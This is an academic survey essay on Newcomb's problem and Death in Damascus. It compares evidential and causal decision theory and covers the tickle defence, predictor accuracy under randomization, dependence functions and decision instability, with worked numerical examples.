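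These results show that someone can know a good deal about herself and still reasonably apply the Predictor's record to her own case, at least approximately. They are less informative about a person near the end of her deliberation. By then, the most relevant thing she knows is which argument has convinced her. A private trait about which she has no particular expectations is a poor model of that knowledge.

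### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued that a rational chooser always knows enough about herself to screen off her act from the forecast. His argument is easiest to follow in a medical example where a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan would enjoy smoking, but choosing to smoke is evidence that she has the lesion. On a simple application of EDT, she should therefore abstain, although nearly everyone thinks she should smoke. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". If Susan notices the craving, she already has that evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke adds nothing to it.

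In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding evidence is what the chooser knows about her own beliefs and desires. In Huttegger's account of the reasoning, the Predictor must be detecting something that also influences the choice, and Eells assumes that this common cause works in a rational person by giving her beliefs and desires that make one of the acts look best. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause, and therefore none about the forecast. In a 1985 passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Eells says that EDT will give correct advice to a person who appropriately monitors her own deliberation.

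Suppose a chooser finds that her beliefs and desires favour taking both boxes, and concludes that there is a 90 per cent chance the Predictor forecast that she would. If Eells is right, q is now 0.1 whichever act she performs. EDT then values taking one box at $100,000 and taking both at $101,000, as CDT does.

The main objection is that the Predictor may be detecting something other than beliefs and desires. David Lewis, whom Huttegger quotes, accepted that Eells's argument works for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be influenced by things other than their beliefs and desires or be unable to tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare two theories by how each performs for someone able to follow it.

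Neal makes the objection without assuming that people know themselves poorly. Two people can have the same beliefs about the game and the same desire for money, yet choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. The common cause could therefore influence the choice by affecting which decision rule a person uses. Eells held that the common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses, but Neal replies that this assumes nobody has made a mistake about decision theory, which is hard to believe after decades of dispute over this problem.

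Neal's objection is persuasive for someone still torn between the two theories, because she discovers which rule she follows only by deciding. It is less persuasive for someone who has long known that she follows CDT, because if the Predictor works by detecting people's decision rules, she already knows which rule it detected.

Mistakes in carrying out a choice cause another problem. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners may each fail to do what they have chosen, and their slips are correlated. A chooser who knows her own beliefs and desires cannot tell from them whether she will slip. If the Predictor can foresee that she will decide to take both boxes but fail to do so, her act is still evidence about the prediction after she has finished deliberating.

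Deliberation might also never reach the point Eells describes. Skyrms supposed that the difference between the million's probability given one box and given both shrinks to zero as the chooser becomes certain of either act. For illustration, let the difference be 3.2p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking one box. The difference is then 0.8 when she is undecided. EDT favours one box while the difference exceeds 0.001, so an undecided evidentialist leans towards one box and p rises. At p = 0.9997 the two acts tie. Above that, taking both boxes looks better and p falls, so she stops there, almost certain that she will take one box.

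Huttegger's fix lets the chooser keep deliberating when the two options are tied. If further reflection continues to weaken the connection between her act and the prediction, taking both boxes becomes the better option, and she eventually becomes certain she will do it. He accepts that this can fail when she believes the Predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by reflecting.

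José Luis Bermúdez argues more generally that in realistic cases a chooser can obtain all the readily available information about the forecast before she acts, so EDT and CDT never really conflict. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, connects this conclusion with Eells's defence. Neal's scenarios are partly an answer to Bermúdez, since a chooser who doesn't know her category cannot find out the forecast by thinking harder. Reuben Stern, another contributor to the volume Gallow reviews, suggests that a rational chooser may regard herself as one of the few people the Predictor cannot predict. Gallow notes that this could change EDT's advice but not CDT's.

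### Two ways to be right nine times in ten

How much self-knowledge matters depends on why the Predictor makes mistakes. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 players have studied philosophy and 450 of them take both boxes, while 450 of the other 500 take one. A Predictor that forecasts two boxes for everyone who has studied philosophy and one box for everyone else correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. Another Predictor could have the same record by foreseeing every choice and then reversing one forecast in ten at random. In the table, each pair gives the chooser's accuracy figure for taking one box, then for taking both.

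| What the chooser knows about herself | Predictor that asks about philosophy | Predictor that reverses one forecast in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| She has studied philosophy | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| She has not studied philosophy | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

A chooser facing the Predictor that asks about philosophy knows what is in the box if she knows her own education and the Predictor's method. Her q is 0 or 1 and stays fixed as she deliberates. If she faces the Predictor that reverses forecasts, nothing she learns about herself helps, because the errors are unrelated to her. The equation q = 0.1 + 0.8p then holds for every p, so she can recompute q as she deliberates. A coin toss that the Predictor could not foresee would be an exception, and Neal proposes a weaker version of condition (k) for that case. She could do better only by learning about the Predictor's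 random device. If she knew that it had reversed her forecast, she would expect the million after taking both boxes and nothing after taking one.

In an online discussion, one participant argued that "right with probability 0.9" doesn't fully specify the problem without a description of the noise. He would take both boxes if the Predictor relied on psychological tests from the chooser's childhood, and one box if it ran a perfect simulation and then added random errors. (Neal thinks CDT's advice can change if the chooser might herself be the simulated person.) Another participant objected that if people could consistently beat the Predictor by reasoning about its method, it would not be right 90 per cent of the time. The first replied that perhaps only a tenth of players reason that way, which is consistent with a 90 per cent record.

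A chooser often won't know which kind of Predictor she faces. Suppose she has studied philosophy and gives probability w to the Predictor that reverses forecasts, and that her choice is not evidence about which kind it is. For her, the Predictor's accuracy is 0.9w if she takes one box and 1 − 0.1w if she takes both, which add up to 1 + 0.8w. EDT therefore favours one box whenever w is above 0.00125, or one in 800. It favours both boxes only if she is almost certain that the Predictor looked only at her education.

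## A chooser who tosses a coin

Randomness in the chooser's decision can invalidate the accuracy figure, whereas random errors inside the Predictor do not, because nothing she knows about herself bears on them. Suppose she draws a ticket from a drum in which a proportion p of the tickets are marked "one box" and the rest "both", and then follows it. The Predictor may know the proportion but cannot foresee which ticket she will draw. She knows the proportion too, so her act credence is p until she draws.

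An undecided person can also have a p of 0.5, but hers may only reflect her ignorance of causes that the Predictor has already examined. With the drum, the Predictor had only the odds to examine.

### Three assumptions that conflict

Take the chooser's probabilities just before the draw, when she knows p and everything else about her situation. Each of these assumptions is plausible by itself:

- Open odds: p is above 0 and below 1.
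- Screening off: given what she knows, her act carries no further information about the forecast, so P(S1 given A1) = P(S1 given A2) = q.
- Accuracy: P(S1 given A1) = P(S2 given A2) = R, and R is above 1/2.

Because the odds are open, both acts have positive probability and all these conditional probabilities exist. Screening off makes P(S1 given A1) equal to q and P(S2 given A2) equal to 1 − q. Accuracy makes both equal to R. Adding q = R and 1 − q = R gives 2R = 1, so R = 1/2, which contradicts the accuracy assumption.

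The conflict remains even if R differs between the two acts. Under screening off, the two accuracies are q and 1 − q, which add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. If the Predictor forecasts one box more often, its accuracy on one-box draws rises and its accuracy on two-box draws falls by the same amount.

Wolpert and Benford, who derive the same conflict with a different proof, also conclude that a chooser who can set any odds, independently of the forecast, can change how accurate the Predictor is. If she takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast was, no Predictor can be right about all her choices. They add that their mathematics contains no time variable, so it applies equally to a Predictor that guesses after the choice. A Predictor that knows the proportion of tickets but has not seen her ticket can guess her choice no more accurately after the draw than before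 it.

They conclude that chooser and Predictor can never set their probabilities independently. That is correct for the drum, but not for every chooser who is merely undecided. The Predictor may have detected the causes of an undecided chooser's decision. If so, the screening-off assumption fails, and she can still hold that R is 0.9.

### How accurate the Predictor can be

Let f be the probability that the Predictor forecasts one box for her. Since the draw is independent of the forecast, overall accuracy is

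pf + (1 − p)(1 − f) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)f

If p is above 1/2, accuracy increases with f, so the Predictor does best to forecast one box every time. If p is below 1/2, it does best to forecast two boxes every time. Its overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. If the coin is fair, the Predictor is right half the time whatever it forecasts. It can be right 90 per cent of the time about a particular player only if that player's p is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

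The Predictor's public record may not show that it is right about only half of the players who toss fair coins. If 10 per cent of players toss fair coins and the Predictor is right about 94.4 per cent of the rest, it is still right about 90 per cent of players overall. A player who intends to toss a coin would be mistaken to apply that 90 per cent figure to herself.

Few people can produce this kind of randomness in their heads. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote for a class. It guessed whether a person would next type "f" or "d", and it was right between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, mainly because people alternate too often. Aaronson could not beat it himself, although he knew how it worked. For one student, it was right only half the time.

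Neal suggests a better mental method: take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them, so the result is random from your point of view. A Predictor that could simulate your thoughts in detail might still foresee it. The three assumptions conflict only when the Predictor can't predict the result either.

### The observer and the coin-tosser

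Neal gives an example in which everyone randomizes and the Predictor still has a good record. Half of the players take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The Predictor always knows which group a player is in, and it predicts one box for the 0.8 group and two boxes for the 0.2 group. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 players.

| | Players who use 0.8 | Players who use 0.2 | All players |
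|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 400, all foreseen | 100, none foreseen | 500, of whom 400 foreseen |
| Take both boxes | 100, none foreseen | 400, all foreseen | 500, of whom 400 foreseen |
| Accuracy given one box | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy given both | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An outside observer who sees only the totals correctly finds that R is 0.8 for each act, as condition (i) requires. But the Predictor sorts players by the odds they choose, so a player who has chosen odds of 0.8 can work out that the Predictor forecast one box for her. That forecast is certain to be right if she draws "one box" and certain to be wrong if she draws "both", so condition (k) fails for her.

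The difference affects EDT's advice. With R = 0.8 for each act, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. For the player who knows she has a 0.8 probability of taking one box, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000. If she draws a "one box" ticket, EDT and CDT both advise her to ignore it. If she could and would do so, her probability of taking one box would not be 0.8, so the drum has to control what she does, perhaps through a machine that hands her the boxes.

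Neal proposes a weaker requirement for such cases, condition (k'). In the notation of condition (k), with her decision to randomize and the odds she has chosen included in B, it is

P(C given B) = R

The player who uses 0.8 satisfies it, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The player who uses 0.2 also satisfies it, because 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Condition (k') lets a randomizing chooser agree with the Predictor's record, but it is a requirement on overall accuracy, and Levi showed that such a requirement is too weak for EDT. It also excludes many choosers. Overall accuracy cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, so a person can satisfy (k') only if her p is at least R or at most 1 − R. This rules out anyone who tosses a fair coin, for any R above 1/2. A person who takes one box with probability 0.95 can satisfy (k') at R = 0.9 if the Predictor forecasts one box for her about 94 per cent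 of the time.

### A dependence function in place of R

If accuracy varies with the chooser's odds, a single R cannot describe the Predictor, but a dependence function can. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses such functions to describe anything whose behaviour depends on how a person is disposed to act, such as a Predictor or a twin who reasons as she does. If the chooser takes one box with probability p, the Predictor forecasts one box with probability F(p), where F is the dependence function. The forecast and the act are separate draws.

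Their example is a Predictor that fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if she is sure to take one box and with probability 0.25 if she is sure to take both. A straight line through these points gives F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Its overall accuracy is

p × F(p) + (1 − p) × (1 − F(p))

= p(0.25 + 0.5p) + (1 − p)(0.75 − 0.5p)

= p² − p + 0.75

This equals (p − 0.5)² + 0.5, so accuracy is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises equally on either side.

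| p | F(p) | Accuracy given one box | Accuracy given both | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | undefined | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | undefined | 0.75 |

The "75 per cent Predictor" is 75 per cent accurate only about people who do not randomize. Its dependence function F(p) is the same line as the earlier equation for q at R = 0.75, since 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. In both cases the chance that the million is there rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as p goes from 0 to 1. But the equation for q describes a Predictor that responds to the act itself and is right three times in four at every p, whereas F(p) describes one that responds only to the odds. Knowing q for every p is therefore not enough to tell how accurate the Predictor is.

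CDT needs only q, so it gives the same advice in both cases. For a chooser with odds p, the expected payoff is

1,000,000 × F(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

which for this Predictor is 251,000 + 499,000p. An evidentialist who is choosing what to put in the drum treats her choice of p as evidence about the forecast and fills the drum with "one box" tickets, expecting $750,000. A causal decision theorist who chooses after the forecast treats its probability as fixed. Each percentage point she moves from one box to both is worth another $10 to her, so she fills the drum with tickets for both.

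Their advice can coincide if she chooses the tickets earlier. If the Predictor will inspect the drum before making its forecast, her choice of tickets causes the forecast, so CDT also recommends p = 1. Cooper and colleagues note that this depends on how the Predictor makes its forecast. If it relies on her DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes however early in her life she commits.

A dependence function can be curved. In another of their examples, Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, her twin Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This equals 1/6 at p = 0, 1/2 at p = 1/2 and 5/6 at p = 1. At p = 0.8 it is about 0.76, while a straight line between the end points would give 0.70. A Predictor with this function would be more sensitive to changes in p near 1/2 than near 0 or 1. Its overall accuracy at p = 0.8 would be about 0.66, compared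 with about 0.83 for a chooser who is certain of one act. "A predictor that simulates the chooser, and perfect accuracy" explains how simulations can produce such functions.

### Stipulations about randomizers

Neal thinks most discussions can ignore randomization, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer one act outright. Whether they can ignore it depends on how the Predictor treats randomizers. Suppose it forecasts whichever act is more likely, which gives it the best possible overall accuracy. An evidentialist choosing tickets can then set p, her probability of taking one box, at 0.51. The Predictor is sure to forecast one box, so she is certain to get the million and has a 49 per cent chance of the extra $1,000. Her expected payoff is $1,000,490, which is $490 more than she would get by always taking one box. She could do slightly better with p = 0.501, and the Predictor would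 then be right only 50.1 per cent of the time.

Nozick blocked this strategy in an endnote to his original paper by stipulating that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Even someone with p = 0.999 finds the box empty and has an expected payoff of $1, so nobody has a reason to randomize. In terms of a dependence function, F(p) is 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1 and jumps to R at p = 1.

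Leaving the box empty for anyone expected to randomize removes the temptation to do so, but it does not make the Predictor accurate about randomizers. If an empty box counts as a forecast of two boxes, the Predictor is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time about people who take one box with probability 0.999. Its stated accuracy can hold only if these people are left out of the calculation, or if "will randomize" is a third possible forecast. Neal also finds the restriction arbitrary, since randomizing is a normal strategy in games. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.

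The rule also needs a definition of randomizing. A person who has decided on one box but might reach for the wrong one has a p slightly below 1. If that chance of error counted as randomizing, every fallible person would find the box empty. The rule must therefore distinguish deliberate use of a chance device from ordinary human error, even when both give the same odds. It is unclear whether the phone-number method counts as randomizing.

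Aaronson suggests a gentler rule in answer to a student who asked whether flipping a coin avoids the paradox. If the Predictor foresees that a person will take one box with probability p, it fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected payoff is then

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The first term covers taking only the opaque box when it is full, the second covers taking both boxes when the opaque box is full, and the third covers taking both when it is empty. The total is highest at p = 1, and Aaronson concludes that randomness does not really change the paradox. Neal observes that EDT still recommends p = 1 and CDT still recommends p = 0.

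Here F(p) = p, so randomizing again lowers overall accuracy, which is p² + (1 − p)². It falls from 1 for someone who does not randomize to 1/2 for someone who tosses a fair coin. EDT and CDT still disagree about which odds to choose. But once the chooser knows her odds and the rule, her act carries no further information about the contents of the box, so EDT, like CDT, prefers a ticket for both boxes.

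Neal mentions an alternative, which is to count a forecast of one box as correct whenever p is at least 1/2, and a forecast of two boxes as correct whenever p is at most 1/2. A Predictor that can read the odds is then always right, even about a player with p = 0.51. But its accuracy now measures how well it forecasts the player's leaning rather than what she takes, so it can no longer be used in EDT's formulas for the two acts.

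The remaining option is to let the Predictor foresee the draw. This keeps R the same for each act at every p by giving up the screening-off assumption. The drum's physical state would lead to both the ticket and the forecast, and since the chooser does not know that state, her ticket is evidence about the forecast. Neal regards such scenarios as fantastic, because the Predictor would have to simulate the chooser's physical surroundings as well as her thoughts. Even a perfect simulation would fail if the draw depended on a chance event that nothing at the time of the forecast determines. The Predictor would then have to see the future, which Neal's definition of the problem excludes.

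The table compares these proposals for a player with p = 0.8. For Nozick's rule, the table counts an empty box as a prediction that the player will take both boxes.

| How the Predictor treats her | Chance of the million | Accuracy given one box, given both | Overall accuracy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the likelier act | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | $1,000,200 |
| Nozick's rule | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.20 | $200 |
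| Aaronson's rule | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.68 | $800,200 |
| Foresees the ticket, then errs one time in ten | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | $740,200 |

Only the Predictor that foresees the ticket is more than 50 per cent accurate for each act.

### Accuracy as the result of two strategies

Game theory also shows why R cannot always be a fixed number. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that the payoffs in the Prisoners' Dilemma are a symmetrical version of those in Newcomb's problem. Each of the dilemma's two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Brams proposes resolving the dilemma by applying the assumption of predictability to both players and treating one as a leader and the other as a follower.

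The payoffs in the standard version of Dorothea and Theodora's dilemma show how such an argument can work. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player matches the other's choice with probability R. Cooperating is then worth 3R, and defecting is worth 2R + 5(1 − R), or 5 − 3R, so cooperating looks better when R is above 5/6.

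This calculation takes R as given before anyone has chosen a strategy, but in a game, how often one player foresees the other's choice depends on what both of them do. If both reason their way to defection, each can predict the other with certainty, so a figure such as 0.9 does not describe their game. If one tosses a fair coin to choose, the other can be right only half the time. Anatol Rapoport raised problems with the fixed figure in a comment published in the same issue as the article.

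The same applies to Newcomb's problem if the Predictor is a player whose only aim is to be right and who must commit to a forecast without seeing the choice. Taking both boxes is dominant for the chooser, so the Predictor forecasts two boxes and is right every time. This is an equilibrium, because neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The Predictor's record is perfect, but it includes no one-boxers, so it is no evidence of what would happen to a chooser who took one box.

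The order of moves can change the outcome. Suppose the chooser thinks that, with probability t, the Predictor will see her choice and adjust the contents of the opaque box before she opens it. Taking one box then raises her chance of the million by t and costs her $1,000, so it is better whenever t is above 0.001. A Predictor that knows her value of t can work out which act she prefers and fill the box to match from the start. It is again right every time, whether she takes one box or both. Her choice depends on her belief about the order of moves, which cannot be inferred from the Predictor's perfect record. If t is above zero, however, her choice may affect what is in the box, so this is no longer the standard problem.

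The game-theoretic objection succeeds where the chooser has a device whose outcome the Predictor cannot foresee and a reason to use it. It does not rule out every fixed R, since a Predictor that foresees each choice and then reverses one forecast in ten at random still has a fixed R. CDT never gives the chooser a reason to use the device in Newcomb's problem, but it can in Death in Damascus, where no settled choice is stable and the self-consistent credence can be one half.

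## Death in Damascus, where no settled choice is stable

In Newcomb's problem, CDT can ignore the chooser's beliefs about herself because one act is dominant. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell a story in which neither act is dominant. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he already knew he would find him in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham told a version in a 1933 play, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates older versions to the ninth century or before.

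Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book to the story. Death fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in on the appointed day. The man knows this and knows that the book already contains an entry for him.

Suppose a chooser in his position has credence p that she will go to Aleppo and credence q that the book names Aleppo. The book is right with probability 0.9 whichever city she chooses. Survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0.

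| | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

CDT values Aleppo at 1 − q and Damascus at q. Since q = 0.1 + 0.8p, as in Newcomb's problem,

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If she is certain she will go to Aleppo, Aleppo's value under CDT is 0.1 and Damascus's is 0.9. If she is certain she will stay, the values are reversed. Neither act is ratifiable, because certainty of either one gives the other the higher value. Damascus is better when p is above 1/2, and Aleppo is better when it is below. Any p other than 1/2 gives some probability to the worse act, so p = 1/2, where the cities tie, is the only self-consistent credence.

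EDT has less trouble with the case. It gives each city a value of 0.1 and is indifferent between them.

### Valued at a half, expected at a tenth

At p = 1/2, CDT values each city at 0.5, which is what a 50 per cent chance of survival is worth. The chooser's own probability of surviving is 0.1. Both numbers come from the same set of credences:

| | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus | Total |
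|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| She stays in Damascus | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

CDT uses the bottom row, which gives each city an even chance of being safe. But she survives only in the two cells where she is in one city and the book names the other, and these add up to 0.1. Her beliefs are consistent, because nearly all of the 0.5 that CDT assigns to Aleppo comes from the 0.45 probability that the book names Damascus and she stays there.

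The q of 0.5 could have two sources. She might intend to toss a fair coin that Death cannot foresee. Each of the four inner cells is then 0.25, her probability of surviving is 0.5, and CDT's values match what she expects. But the 0.9 is then false in her case, as the proof in "A chooser who tosses a coin" requires. Alternatively, she may not know how she will decide. The 0.9 can then stand, and she should expect to die nine times in ten. CDT's calculation is the same in both cases because q is 0.5 in both, so it does not distinguish an even credence from an even chance.

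The size of the mismatch depends on p. With accuracy fixed at 0.9, she has a 0.1 chance of surviving in either city. CDT's value for Aleppo exceeds this by 0.8(1 − p), and its value for Damascus exceeds it by 0.8p. If we weight each excess by the probability that she performs the corresponding act, the total is 1.6p(1 − p).

| p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Average, weighted by p | Her probability of surviving |
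|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When an agent is certain of her act, CDT's value for that act equals what she expects to get from it. This is why there is no gap between the two in Newcomb's problem. A causalist there is sure that she will take both boxes, and she expects to win $101,000, which is also CDT's value for taking both.

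The payoffs in Newcomb's problem also help to hide the error in CDT's forecasts while she is undecided. At p = 0.5, CDT's value for one box is $400,000 less than one-boxers win on average, and its value for both is $400,000 more than two-boxers win, so the average of the two values is correct. The errors cancel at every p when each is weighted by the probability of that choice, because the visible $1,000 is worth the same whether or not the million is there. In Death in Damascus, a city's value depends entirely on where Death is, and both of CDT's values are too high.

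A causalist can answer that the values are meant to rank the acts by what each would bring about, not to serve as forecasts, and that only the difference between them matters for the ranking. This is a fair defence when she only has to choose between the cities. It is weaker when she must compare a city with something whose worth she can forecast, such as a wager (see "Bets against the predictor") or the coin she can buy in Arif Ahmed's version of the story.

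### When one city costs more

Suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the value of her life. CDT's value for Aleppo falls to 0.8 − 0.8p, while Damascus is still worth 0.1 + 0.8p. The two are equal when 1.6p = 0.7, so p = 0.4375. At that point q is 0.45 and CDT values each city at 0.45.

More generally, for a cost c and an accuracy R, the self-consistent credence is

p = 1/2 − c / [2(2R − 1)]

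With R = 0.9, it reaches zero when c is 0.8. If the journey costs more than that, staying in Damascus is better even for someone who is certain she will stay, so the problem has a stable solution.

Below that cost, the equilibrium leaves her worse off than a firm decision to stay would. She has a 0.1 chance of surviving in either city, and at p = 0.4375 she expects to spend 0.04375 on travel, so her expected value is about 0.056. EDT values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 0.1, so it recommends staying. Soares and Levinstein make the same complaint in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) about a version in which life is worth $1,000, the journey costs $1 and Death is never wrong. In that equilibrium she flees with probability 0.4995, so she pays the dollar almost half the time while knowing she will die either way.

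The book could also predict one act better than the other, as Armendt mentions. If it is right 90 per cent of the time about people who go to Aleppo and 60 per cent of the time about people who stay, the equilibrium is at p = 0.2. CDT again rates the cities equal, at 0.5 each, although her chance of surviving is 0.1 if she goes and 0.4 if she stays.

### How deliberation gets there

Few people would begin with a credence of exactly 1/2, but Skyrms's model of deliberation describes how a chooser might arrive at it. She repeatedly compares the acts with the status quo, which is what she currently expects from the whole situation, and each time becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform the acts that beat it. Skyrms says that rules that revise credences this way "seek the good". They stop changing her credences when no act looks better than the status quo.

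In the following table, she starts 90 per cent sure that she will go to Aleppo. At each step she changes p by some multiple of U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus).

| Step | Multiple of 0.25 | Multiple of 1 | Multiple of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

A cautious chooser approaches p = 1/2 from one side. A bolder one overshoots it repeatedly, by less each time, and the boldest swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. According to Armendt, a chooser who adjusts continuously will always reach the equilibrium, while one who adjusts in separate steps may need to make progressively smaller changes. All three columns assume that the book's accuracy stays at 0.9. This assumption affects the chooser's chance of surviving at p = 1/2 more than it affects where the equilibrium lies.

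James Joyce's 2012 article *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* gives a reason for this repeated revision. As Soares and Levinstein explain it, a chooser who is initially 90 per cent sure that she will stay in Damascus finds that fleeing looks much better. Since she believes that she acts on such findings, this is evidence that she will flee, and so that Death will be in Aleppo. She gives up nothing to get this evidence, and a choice based on her initial credences would ignore it. She should keep revising her credences until her calculations give her no new evidence.

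This also answers an objection from Andy Egan, who argued in 2007 that CDT endorses acts the chooser can confidently expect to turn out badly. In Joyce's version of Egan's example, a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but ruins their aim. Eight in ten people with the lesion would shoot, and they always miss, while only one in ten of the others would shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. With a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion, she values shooting at 2, so CDT favours it even though two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion and miss.

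Armendt replies that shooting was the better option under CDT only given her beliefs at that moment. As she becomes inclined to shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and once that credence passes 1/4, holding fire is better under CDT. If the proportions stay fixed, the probability of shooting at equilibrium is about 0.32.

Armendt's reply answers the objection that CDT simply tells her to shoot, but the gap remains. At the equilibrium, CDT values both acts at 0, but the average outcome for people who shoot is about −16.7, so she should expect about −5.4 overall. The case involves no Predictor, only a common cause of the act and the bad result.

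### What she does at the equilibrium

The dynamics end with a credence, but she still has to choose a city, and causalists disagree about which acts are permissible. William Harper argued in 1986 that only the mixed act is, going to each city with the equilibrium probability. In his words, the chooser "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Joyce allows her to perform any act that has a positive probability at the equilibrium, or to toss a coin with any bias she likes.

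In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) considers decision instability a real problem for CDT and develops "deliberational decision theory" to escape it. Soares and Levinstein read him as holding that the theory settles only what the agent should believe about her act, not which act is rational. They assume that she chooses by flipping a mental coin whose bias matches her credence. Someone who often faces such choices, and whose credence that she will perform a given act is 0.5005 each time, would be badly calibrated if she performed it 90 per cent of the time.

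Picking a city seems to undermine the reasoning that permitted the choice. If she breaks the tie in favour of Aleppo and knows that she has, p rises to nearly 1, q rises to nearly 0.9, and Damascus looks nine times as good as Aleppo. Lu (2018) concludes in *On Dicing with Death* that a person who knows which act she will perform has left the equilibrium and is no longer following CDT's recommendation.

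A causalist could reply, following Joyce, that when she picks a city she has used all her information and the two cities are tied, so she needs no reason to choose one over the other, and whatever she learns from her pick comes too late to count. This is convincing if she acts as soon as she picks. But in Gibbard and Harper's story, the man rides through the night. A causalist on the road to Aleppo has hours to notice where she is going, and as long as she can still get back to Damascus in time, according to CDT she should turn back.

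Harper's mixed act does better here if Death cannot predict the coin. After it lands, she knows that she is bound for Aleppo, but the result is not evidence about the book, so q is still 1/2 and she has no reason to turn back. Harper explicitly assumed that Death cannot predict the result of such a device, even one inside the chooser's head, so his solution drops the assumption that Death predicts her choice with 0.9 accuracy. If Death can foresee how she breaks the tie, her pick is evidence about the book and the objection returns.

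Paul Weirich described a version of the case in which Death notices if someone randomizes, and then interrupts his schedule to find that person. Armendt accepts that tossing a coin may be a good idea, but warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it.

On Arntzenius's view, as Soares and Levinstein describe it, the objection does not arise, because the theory never recommended the act. But this leaves a person in danger with no advice about where to go. Schwarz (2021), in *CDT for reflective agents*, considers a related position, that the main aim of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision. He also offers a case that poses a problem for it. Death is right only 60 per cent of the time, but his sister is watching and will immediately kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The chooser has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if she picks a city outright,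 and no chance if she deliberates until she is undecided. Schwarz thinks she should perhaps just pick one of the cities, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses the gap to argue against CDT. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where the chooser goes. Death can predict whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land. If she refuses, he can predict her choice of city almost perfectly. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should pay.

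CDT never recommends paying for the coin. It values the cities at 1 − q and q, which add up to 1, so the better city is always worth at least 0.5. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so it is worth 0.5 minus the fee, whatever q is. In Soares and Levinstein's version, where life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, buying the coin is worth $499 and going to the better city is worth at least $500.

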